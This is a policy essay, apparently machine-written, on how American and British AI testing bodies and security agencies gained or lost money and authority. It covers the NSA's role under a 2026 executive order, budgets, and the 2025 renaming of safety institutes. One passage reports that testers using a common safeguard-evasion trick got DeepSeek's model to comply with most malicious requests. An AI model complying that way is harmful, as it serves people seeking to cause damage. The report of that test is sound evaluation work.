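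American officials can get much of the centre's service for nothing. AI companies test their own models and publish some of the results. They also hire independent evaluators, a practice that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting. Britain pays AISI to test models, most of them American, and shares the findings. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the companies arrange their own. An appropriator looking for savings could reasonably ask the same thing. One answer is that companies can limit an outside evaluator's access or drop the evaluator altogether. They can do that to the centre too, since it needs their consent, but the government is at least harder to ignore.

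Those two failures explain why Congress did not pay more. To explain why the centre was so quiet, we have to drop another of Niskanen's assumptions, that a bureau does its own promotion under a head who has a secure job, decides what to publicise and makes the offer to the sponsor. The US centre has had none of that independence since the spring of 2026. The administration controls who leads it and which officials stay, and presumably has some say over what it publishes. Anyone at the centre who wanted to use the July break-ins to ask for a bigger budget had no director to make the request and no published findings to support it.

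The American case is a weaker test of the theory than the flat budget suggests, because the institute gave few warnings, and the theory doesn't predict more money without them. The institute's conduct before 2026 does count against the theory. It had its own leadership, a sympathetic president and staff who were privately worried, yet it described itself to Congress mainly as a partner for industry. A bureau that wanted the largest possible budget would at least have tried another approach after the first refusal.

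The Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, so the centre's sponsor is about to change. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The new members arrive in January 2027, after the stopgap runs out, and may inherit the unfinished bills. If they give the centre the $27 million or the $100 million, its own warnings are unlikely to be the cause, because the money will follow a year in which it had stopped publishing.

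## Intelligence and security agencies: money, access and authority

While Congress kept the US centre's budget flat, the White House gave a say over AI to a much larger agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the American government's most secret networks. Since June 2026 the NSA's director has had the job of deciding which AI models are so good at hacking that the government should try to examine them before release. The job came with no new money, so it does not show up in budgets.

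### Authority and secrecy as the prize

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained how a topic becomes a security matter in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a speaker claims that something people value, often the nation itself, may not survive unless the government goes beyond its ordinary rules. If the audience accepts the claim, the speaker has securitised the topic; otherwise the speaker has only made a "securitising move". The audience can be the public, but where secrets are involved it is often a president or a few ministers.

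In Niskanen's model, a frightened sponsor pays a bureau more for its output. In securitisation theory, a frightened audience lets an agency keep secrets, skip the usual consultation or overrule a company. An agency can gain these powers without a budget increase. Secrecy may also help its budget later, because few people are allowed to see the accounts of a classified programme.

Buzan and his colleagues deliberately set aside whether the danger was real, so their theory can't be used to tell threat inflation from a sound warning. Secrecy makes the two even harder to tell apart. Historians, for example, could apply the evidence test to the missile gap only after the CIA had declassified its estimates.

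### The company that "safety" keeps

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) studied how governments write about AI, using official texts from the European Union, the United States and China dated 2023 to 2025. They counted how often two terms appeared together within a sliding 15-word window, then scored each pair by comparing its count with the number expected by chance. A score of 1 means that the two terms always appear together, and 0 means that they appear together no more often than expected by chance.

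In the European texts, the closest neighbour of "safety" was "health" (0.52), as it might be in rules for machinery or medical devices. In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.38), followed by "reliability" (0.34), both qualities of a well-engineered product. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and its closest neighbour was "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments share a vocabulary but are regulating different things.

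The European result is based on hundreds of windows, but the American one is based on very little data. A word that occurs once falls into 15 overlapping windows, and "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15. So each word seems to have occurred only once in the American texts, probably in a list next to "safety". "Security" appeared much more often, and its score with "safety" was only 0.15.

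The most connected words in the American texts included "risk", "right" and "privacy", and the most influential included "education", "employment" and "finance". This suggests American officials were not yet writing about AI mainly as a threat to the nation, at least in the public texts that Guo and Zhang chose. The study is less useful on motives, because Guo and Zhang assume that governments have securitised AI and don't look at who gained.

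### The NSA's early role

In September 2023, a few weeks before the Bletchley summit, the NSA's director, General Paul Nakasone, announced an AI Security Center to bring together the agency's existing work on protecting AI systems. This reorganisation gave the NSA no new legal power.

In October 2024 Joe Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security, which his executive order on AI had called for. In it he told the NSA to develop quick classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks, and gave the Energy Department the nuclear and radiological tests. He made the civilian centre the main point of contact for companies. There is no public sign that the NSA had asked for more.

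That division of work came under strain in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because it was good at finding software flaws. So the warning came from a company, and AISI's tests supported it.

The NSA did not wait for a new policy before using Anthropic's Mythos model. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that month that the agency was already using it, even though the Pentagon, which the NSA is part of, had blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over how the military could use its models. The NSA presumably wants the model badly if it is using it despite its own department's blacklist.

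The NSA wanted to use AI models as well as inspect them. According to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks*, the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, set up a joint task force to put commercial AI on the most highly classified networks. The AI Security Center was to supply most of the technical expertise.

### An order that Trump cancelled and then signed

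The push for a stronger policy came mainly from a few senior officials. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) names Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles as the people who saw Mythos as a national security emergency. The intelligence agencies were competing with the Commerce Department over who should test models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026). When Nextgov/FCW asked the NSA about its part in the plan, a spokesperson referred the question to the White House.

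Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May. The night before and that morning he spoke to Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, an investor who had been his AI adviser until March. He then called off the ceremony because the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Görgen points out that the draft was voluntary and expressly ruled out licensing. In the language of securitisation, the officials had made a securitising move, and Trump, the audience they most needed to persuade, had rejected it.

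Twelve days later Trump signed a similar text in private, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order, which does not contain the word "safety", directs the NSA, the Treasury and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose.

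The May draft would have allowed 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice-President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won on timing but lost overall, because Trump signed almost the same document.

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, argued in Breaking Defense (2026) that companies can refuse access but not the label, which the NSA assigns using a benchmark they can neither see nor contest. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a law firm's summary, adds that refusing could damage a company's reputation and draw national security scrutiny, so taking part may be close to compulsory in practice.

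The order bars agencies from using the scheme to create a licence or permit. It provides no funds, and the agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", a standard phrase that limits them to the money Congress has approved. An agency seeking a larger budget would have gained little from the order.

The NSA clearly wanted the access. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August that the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it wants access to "all" AI models. Kosiba also said the agency was engaging heavily with the leading companies (Defense One, 2026). But he was speaking nearly three months after the order, so his remarks are weak evidence that the agency had lobbied for it.

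Cairncross was the clearest winner. A Wall Street Journal report, republished by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, called the order a win for him and Bessent. Cairncross and other officials then told the US centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the order. Some officials took this as a sign that he and his allies wanted more say over testing, and some were upset that a new group would do work the centre was already doing. The centre appears to have stopped publishing as a result of this contest over testing.

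The White House did not give the NSA everything it might have wanted. In August it told developers that the voluntary tests would exclude open models. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), Cairncross said on the same day that he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI. Excluding open models was odd if officials were thinking mainly about danger, because nobody can recall such a model after its release, so commercial considerations seem to have prevailed.

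### A bill for compulsory review

Two members of Congress want to remove the choice that companies have under the June order. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it or after changing it substantially. They would also have to provide information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

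The NSA would have 30 days, and could take 30 more. The company could then generally deploy the model only if it had implemented the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the company could deploy the model anyway, so the NSA could not block it by delaying. The Commerce Department would write the regulations.

Neither AISI nor the US centre has had a power like this. But the proposal came from legislators, and there is no public record of the NSA asking for it. Gottheimer described cooperation with intelligence leaders as constructive, which could mean anything from a courtesy briefing to help with the drafting. He resembles the eager committee members in Niskanen's account. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new members arrive in January, and Gottheimer is already talking about what the next Congress might do.

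### An intelligence chief who opposes a pause

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Trump prefers the name "super intelligence" for AI in general. Clayton's office, ODNI, coordinates the American intelligence agencies. Clayton, a corporate lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, had been director for two months. He has no background in the technology industry, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026), an AFP report.

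The force seems to have been Trump's own idea. He had said in September that he would create one modelled on the Space Force, the military branch created in his first term. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The force has 120 days, until about the start of February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. So far it has concentrated on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026).

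Clayton's public statements only partly fit the idea that the intelligence services talked up AI's dangers to win this role. In a television interview the month before, he called super intelligence a "national security issue", but he also argued against a pause in development because other countries would carry on, as KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Trump was dismissing warnings from the industry at the time, so an alarmist would probably not have got the job.

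Clayton mainly described the danger of losing a race with other countries. Officials who present AI as a security issue in this way want companies to build it faster, and they can make their case without warning about the risks of AI itself. The policy that followed Mythos addressed both kinds of threat. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Trump told the FBI and ODNI in a June memorandum to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. He also told agencies to guard the models and their data centres from foreign adversaries.

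The intelligence services have still gained authority. DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton now leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, which are well outside an intelligence director's usual work. He gained this authority after treating AI as a security matter, though he had not warned that the technology itself was too dangerous to build.

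### Who can check a secret test?

In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objects that outsiders will learn little from the NSA's work. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give any role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Journalists and researchers will not be able to obtain the benchmark or its results through freedom of information requests. Görgen compares the arrangement with the Food and Drug Administration, whose rules are open to public comment and whose decisions companies can challenge in court.

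The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, worried about the use of such powers. In June the government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The Brennan Center called the ban chaotic and thought it might show how the administration would regulate AI. Of the measures taken after Mythos, this ban looks most like what Buzan and his colleagues meant by going beyond the ordinary rules.

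Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, made a different objection in 2024, arguing that Washington's focus on whether AI might help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon had crowded out discussion of the AI that armies already use for surveillance and to choose targets. On this view, the focus benefits security agencies because it lets them appear as inspectors of a dangerous technology when they are also among its heaviest users.

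Defenders reply that some tests need people with security clearances. Gottheimer says that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the clearances to replace government reviews. Görgen reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access. The argument is very strong for nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret by law and an uncleared tester could not tell whether a model's answer was correct.

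The argument is weaker for hacking, the only risk the June order covers. AISI published its Mythos results in April, and private researchers test models for the same skills. Hickok concedes that a public benchmark would show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. That is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but a weak one for withholding the number of models tested or leaving Congress without a summary.

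The NSA also has a conflict of interest that a civilian tester lacks, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. For years it kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows to itself and used it for spying. Hackers later obtained and published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and in 2017 criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Trump's order partly addresses this concern by putting the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, with the NSA as only one of its partners.

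### American money

ODNI publishes one figure a year for the National Intelligence Program, which covers most American intelligence work outside purely military operations. ExecutiveGov gives the recent totals:

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $71.7 billion | |
| 2024 | $76.5 billion | up 6.7% |
| 2025 | $73.3 billion | down 4% |
| 2026 | $78.1 billion | up 6.5% |

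The 2026 total was $3.8 billion below the request and only 2 per cent above the 2024 total, before allowing for inflation. The total fell in 2025, the fiscal year in which Biden signed his memorandum, so the memorandum brought no visible reward. The 2026 fiscal year began six months before Mythos, so Mythos can't explain most of that year's increase.

The published totals could not reveal an AI effect, because they have changed by $3 billion to $5 billion every year. An AI programme ten times the size of the US centre would cost about $100 million, or 0.13 per cent of the 2026 total. For 2027 the agencies asked for $82 billion, almost the same as their request the year before. They also asked for $50 billion for the separate Military Intelligence Program, up from the $31 billion it received in 2026. Some of that increase may be for AI, but the published figures do not show how much.

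CISA's public budget is evidence against the theory that agencies gain money by warning about AI risk. In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos, the White House proposed cutting the agency's 2027 budget by about $707 million, or roughly a quarter. It had sought a cut of about $490 million the previous year, which Congress resisted. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* quotes the official reason, that CISA was "more focused on censorship than on protecting the nation's critical systems". The president and his allies had resented the agency's work on election security for years.

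In June Trump still gave CISA new duties under his order. On 10 June the agency issued a binding directive telling civilian departments how to prioritise security flaws. CISA linked the directive to AI, which was helping people find and exploit flaws faster, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. CISA is the agency one would most expect to gain from fear of AI-assisted hacking.

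In November, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA, roughly 3 per cent more than it received for 2026. That included at least $5 million for automated security testing with AI, so AI can explain only a small part of the increase. In the budget model, the sponsor cares only about what a bureau produces and what it costs. The White House also cared about CISA's political loyalties, which seem to have mattered more to it than the threat.

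### British money

Britain keeps the core budgets of its intelligence agencies secret too, publishing one combined figure for MI5, MI6 and the eavesdropping agency GCHQ. But in the October 2026 Budget, the chancellor, John Healey, announced several sums for AI-related security by name. Professional Security lists them:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million |
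| Stronger cyber defences | £154 million |
| AISI | £120 million |
| Vulnerability centre at the National Cyber Security Centre | £70 million |
| First phase of a national Cyber Shield | £60 million |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million |

The items add up to £609 million, but the £154 million may include some of the smaller cyber projects, in which case the total could be as low as £479 million. Either way, AISI received a quarter of the money or less. In the same Budget, Healey gave £140 million to a unit that invests in British AI companies, so the government spent several times as much on AI's dangers as on this investment.

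The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, so its £70 million is a clear case of an intelligence agency gaining money from concern about AI. The centre had itself warned in January 2024 that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the following two years, though unevenly and mostly by improving existing methods. The events of 2026 suggest that this restrained forecast was, if anything, too mild. The money arrived almost three years after the warning, following the PHP flaws and the break-ins by AI agents, so the warning probably did not prompt the Treasury's decision.

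Some of the Cyber Shield money will go to companies. The project includes a £25 million challenge fund and will work with the British cyber-security industry to develop AI agents that defend networks. These firms, unlike the AI companies that AISI tests, are the kind of ally Niskanen had in mind.

The biosecurity money is harder to judge because it is the largest item on the list, yet the public evidence of harm is much thinner than for hacking, where AI has already helped attackers. A government that inflated threats might well spend most on the danger outsiders find hardest to check, but a careful government might also spend most on biosecurity. One engineered epidemic could kill more people than any cyberattack has so far, and a government that waited for evidence of harm would be acting only after an epidemic had begun.

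## The 2025 move away from the word "safety"

In 2025 the British and American governments both took the word "safety" out of the names of their AI testing bodies. This is some evidence against the theory that such bodies depend on fear of AI, because an agency that did would have a good reason to defend the word, and there is no public sign that either tried.

### Paris and Munich

The series of summits that began at Bletchley with Sunak's AI Safety Summit reached Paris in February 2025. Emmanuel Macron called the Paris meeting the AI Action Summit and used it to attract investment to France.

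In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) told delegates on 11 February that he had come to discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He wanted American AI to remain the world's "gold standard", with light regulation, no ideological bias and plenty of new jobs. He said nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), an approving opinion piece, also quotes his concession that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

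Vance still warned of danger, but from foreign governments and regulators rather than from the machines. He said that authoritarian governments were stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda, and that countries which bought their cheap technology were "chaining" themselves to a master. He also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

More than 60 nations supported the summit's joint statement, but the United States did not sign it (Associated Press, 2025). Britain also refused, partly because it thought the text did not adequately address national security.

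Three days later Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and work with the defence ministry's scientists, but would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle added that its work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with the new team and the exclusion of those two subjects.

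Kyle gave several reasons for the new name over the next ten days. In a video report by Brooksl, he said he wanted "to be honest with the public" about the work the institute is really doing. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, he wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, though he cited no survey (Kyle, 2025). In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, he said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on" (Kyle, 2025).

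That last reason is mostly right. The institute had concentrated on weapons, hacking and loss of control, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, also said it had focused on security from the start. But its founding plan of November 2023 listed biased outputs and discrimination among the harms it would test for, and in early 2024 it published examples of racial bias in AI image generators, so Kyle was also narrowing its remit.

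He did not mention Washington, but the timing looks suspicious. Vance spoke at the same conference that day and attacked European governments over free speech. A body that tests whether AI can help build biological weapons would have little reason to disclaim any interest in free speech unless somebody was likely to accuse it of censorship. Vance's Paris speech can't have caused the change by itself, since three days is a short time to arrange a new team and several partnerships. But Trump had won the election in November, and Keir Starmer was due to visit him at the end of February.

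### Washington changes its words

The American change started before anyone announced a new name. Wired reported that in March 2025 NIST sent the US institute's outside research partners a revised agreement, which dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness and added a request to reduce "ideological bias".

On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The title of the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". His main reason, quoted by CIO Dive, was that for too long "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the centre would focus more on AI's commercial potential while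 still looking for vulnerabilities.

Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, called Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" because he wanted the centre to hold AI systems to national security standards but also promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Some supporters of AI safety were relieved. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

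The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of testing institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Canada and Japan kept "safety" in the names of their own institutes.

Trump went further on 29 September 2026, when he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites and reports. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* includes the full text. The order gave SI the existing legal definition of AI, so it changed only the word. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress to consider. Within about two months, the US centre got its third name, which included "Super Intelligence".

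Trump's reason for replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" was that "artificial" undersells the technology. "It's not artificial. It's very powerful," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The Hindustan Times attributed the change to AI's unpopularity, citing a Quinnipiac poll in which 71 per cent wanted stricter guardrails and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. If he wanted to reassure people, the new term was an odd choice, because in the same month more than 70 British MPs and peers were asking their government to ban superintelligence.

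### Three readings

The renaming does not clearly refute the theory that agencies profit from fear. Such agencies should keep frightening words, but dropping "safety" counts against the theory only if the word frightens people and agencies choose their own names. Both assumptions are doubtful. "Safety" is also a familiar word on fire doors and children's car seats. "Security" suggests enemies, so Britain may have chosen a more alarming name than the one it dropped.

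A more cynical reading is that the renaming confirms Niskanen's theory that a bureau supplies whatever its sponsor will fund. The new sponsors were Starmer's government, which wanted growth, and Trump's, which wanted technological dominance, so the agencies described the same work in those terms.

The new names may instead reflect only the preferences of elected governments. Kyle said "I'm rebranding it", and Lutnick acted "under the direction of President Trump". The agencies' staff may have had no say.

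These readings lead to different expectations about what happened after the renaming:

| Reading | Budget | Research topics | Published warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agencies never lived on fear | The new name makes no difference | No change | As frequent and as serious as before |
| The agencies sell what the sponsor wants | Holds up or grows | Drop what the sponsor dislikes and add what it fears | Move towards dangers the sponsor already recognises |
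| Ministers choose the names | Follows the government's general spending plans | Change only where ministers ask | Continue until ministers stop them |

### What changed in practice

The new names did not bring in money. Four months after AISI put "security" in its name, the Treasury slightly reduced the institute's yearly budget, in the same spending review that gave the intelligence agencies an increase. The US centre's budget stayed the same. Both results count against the cynical reading, but the American one does so less because the institute may have been at risk of closure. Its director left in February 2025, and the administration was preparing to dismiss recently hired staff across NIST. If the new name saved the institute, a flat budget was a good result. Nobody can check this, because no second American institute kept the old name.

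AISI did stop testing for bias. Kyle told Onwurah that his department was addressing it through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That competition offered companies about £400,000 in total when it opened in 2023, less than 1 per cent of what AISI received in 2025/26. However, AISI continued its other research on AI's effects on society, including the large study of political persuasion it published in *Science*.

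In the United States bias returned with a new meaning. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet, lists a July 2025 order that stopped federal agencies from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas". That September the US centre published an evaluation in which models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading claims by the Chinese government about four times as often as the American models it tested. Testing a model's answers for bias had been suspect in March, but it was welcome by September, once the testers were looking for a Chinese bias. I can't think of better evidence for the cynical reading in either country.

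Tests for dangerous capabilities continued in both countries. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, with partners that included Canada's institute. Control sounds less like "security" than the rest of AISI's work does, but Kyle had allowed for it in his letter, where he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. AISI's most worrying results on hacking came in 2026.

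The US centre's DeepSeek evaluation was alarming too. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The finding suited an administration that wanted the world to buy American AI, though that doesn't make it wrong. Officials could still describe American AI as dangerous if they used other words. In his June 2026 order on models that are good at hacking, Trump wrote that advanced AI raised "new national security considerations". The centre stopped publishing evaluations only when White House officials told it to.

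The idea that ministers choose names therefore fits Britain rather well. Kyle changed the institute's name and removed one subject from its work, and the rest continued. The cynical reading fits America better, but it is unclear who was being cynical. NIST issued the revised agreement in March 2025, three months before Lutnick acted, so somebody inside the agency changed the vocabulary early. That person may have been a career official protecting the institute or a political appointee carrying out the president's wishes.

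Some critics linked the new British name to military use of AI. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took the partnership with defence scientists as a sign that the government was turning to military and security uses of advanced AI. Two of AI Now's researchers, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the word "safety" had lost its meaning before any minister removed it. For engineers, safety means keeping a system from harming people or its surroundings, and they judge it against an agreed limit. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, suggested that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people. No government has agreed such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety groups borrowed the engineers'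 word without the limits, and used talk of an arms race and of extinction to speed up military adoption.

Their claim about motives is stronger than their evidence, since many people who warn about extinction want AI development to slow down. But their point about limits helps explain why the renaming was so easy. Neither government had promised to keep AI below any stated level of risk, so dropping the word didn't break a promise.

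### What promotion pays

Officials who wanted more funding had a reason to stop talking about danger in 2025. In June the Treasury set aside £240 million for AISI from the £2 billion growth budget for the AI Opportunities Action Plan. That left up to £1.76 billion, about seven times as much, for the rest of the plan. The government also promised up to £500 million to its Sovereign AI unit, which supports British AI companies and had negotiated the agreement with Anthropic that Kyle announced alongside AISI's new name.

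The American gap is much wider. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) compares the programme in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, but the programme had no defined budget. Eight months later Kratsios promised $5 billion for AI in science, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). Even if agencies spread that over ten years, they would spend $500 million a year, 50 times the US centre's annual budget.

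| Announced | For promoting AI | For testing AI or guarding against it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2025 | Up to £1.76 billion, the growth plan without AISI's share | £240 million for AISI |
| Britain, October 2026 | £140 million to invest in British AI companies | £479 million to £609 million for AI-related security |
| United States, 2026 | $5 billion for AI in science, from existing agencies | About $10 million for the US centre |

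The comparison is limited because supercomputers and research grants cost more than testing, however they are described, and because some of the American security money is secret. The $5 billion also may not be new money. Kovac reports that it will come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies while total federal research funding falls. Because AI's share of that shrinking total is growing, scientists have a strong reason to describe their work as AI research.

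On its *Super Intelligence* page, the NSF now claims to have funded "super intelligence research since the early 1960s" and to invest more than $700 million a year in the field. The page's link to funding in "SI" opens a search for the words "artificial intelligence". The NSF was obeying a presidential order, so the page is not evidence of greed, but it does show that an official label can change completely while the programmes stay the same.

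By October 2026, after that summer's break-ins by AI agents, British officials could apparently get more money by warning about AI's dangers than by promoting its opportunities, though the chancellor may have promoted AI in other parts of the Budget. An official who cared only about money would have talked about opportunity in 2025 and danger in 2026, but AISI published worrying results in both years.

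### Inflated promises

In Niskanen's model, a bureau that wants the biggest budget will promise benefits or warn of dangers, depending on which brings in more money. In the invented example of a testing bureau, *a* is roughly what the first test is worth to the sponsor, and it starts at 100, which gives such a bureau £2.4 million. If a promise of growth would raise *a* to 120 and a warning would raise it only to 110, the bureau would get £3.5 million by promising growth and about £2.9 million by warning, so it should promise growth. If a serious incident then meant that a warning would raise *a* to 130, the bureau would get about £4.1 million by warning, and it should switch.

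A fair critic would therefore look as hard for inflated promises as for inflated threats, and they are easy to find. Vance told the Paris summit that AI "will never replace human beings", though its effect on jobs was, and still is, disputed. Trump justified the new term "super intelligence" by citing the "limitless opportunities" he said the technology creates. When Sunak described the worst that AI could do, he added that it was unlikely and that experts disagreed. Neither Vance nor Trump qualified these claims in a similar way.

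British ministers were only slightly more careful. When they launched the growth plan in January 2025, they said AI could be worth up to £47 billion a year to the economy, a figure that assumed full adoption. This resembles the Cato Institute's subtler form of inflation, in which the speaker mentions a real possibility and leaves the listener to guess how likely it is.

Promises may also be harder to withdraw than warnings. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe a study by Bareis and Katzenbach (2022), which compared official AI documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach suggested that such talk makes it hard for governments to change course, because they then have to show returns on their investments and keep their promises. A minister who has put £2 billion into AI would find it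 embarrassing to announce that the benefits look smaller than expected. But promises are eventually easier to check than warnings, because economists can measure growth.

In Paris, Vance advised governments to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety rules, and to ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. That is a good question, and Yandle's story about bootleggers raises it too. But Vance didn't apply it to companies that want light regulation, cheap power and government contracts, which are often the same companies. Their interests are as much a reason to discount their promises about AI as their warnings.

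### Could the theory ever be wrong?

A theory that predicts inflated threats and inflated promises equally well may predict nothing. The philosopher Karl Popper made this complaint in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) about the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who dies trying to save the child. Adler's theory could explain both, since each man might need to prove to himself that he dared to do it. Popper thought this ability to explain opposite actions was a weakness, although it looked like a strength.

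The claim that officials say whatever suits them has the same fault. It can explain warnings by saying that officials benefit from fear, an end to warnings by a change of sponsor, and a flat budget by saying that officials wanted influence or tried to get money and failed. The events of 2025 could not have contradicted this version of the theory, so they do not support it either.

The events of 2025 could have disproved narrower versions of the argument. The claim that agencies do best by stressing the dangers of AI did badly, because most of the new money went to promoting AI. The claim that they adopt their sponsor's vocabulary held up well in America, where NIST's language changed before its AI centre was renamed, and moderately well in Britain. The most damaging version, that agencies change their findings to please the sponsor, has the least support. AISI's results did not become milder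 when ministers were talking about growth, and nobody can judge the US centre's recent results because it has stopped publishing them.

To test the theory properly, critics would have to use documents the agency did not write, such as manifestos and spending plans, to work out what its sponsor wants, and then predict how the agency will respond. The October 2026 Budget makes this possible for AISI, because Britain now pays more for evidence of danger than it did a year earlier. If the theory is right, AISI should start describing similar test results in more alarming terms over the next year or two. Outside researchers could compare its wording with its test scores and with other testers' accounts of the same models. If the wording still matches the scores at the end of 2027, the critics should drop the claim for AISI.

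## American legislators who campaigned on AI risk

Ministers can warn about AI mid-term, but American legislators who do so soon face an election. If AI risk is a good issue for a political entrepreneur, it should bring votes, higher office or at least a reputation. In 2026 two Democrats who had written state laws on advanced AI ran for Congress. One lost after making AI the centre of his campaign, while the other campaigned mostly on other issues and won.

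### Alex Bores and the $27 million primary

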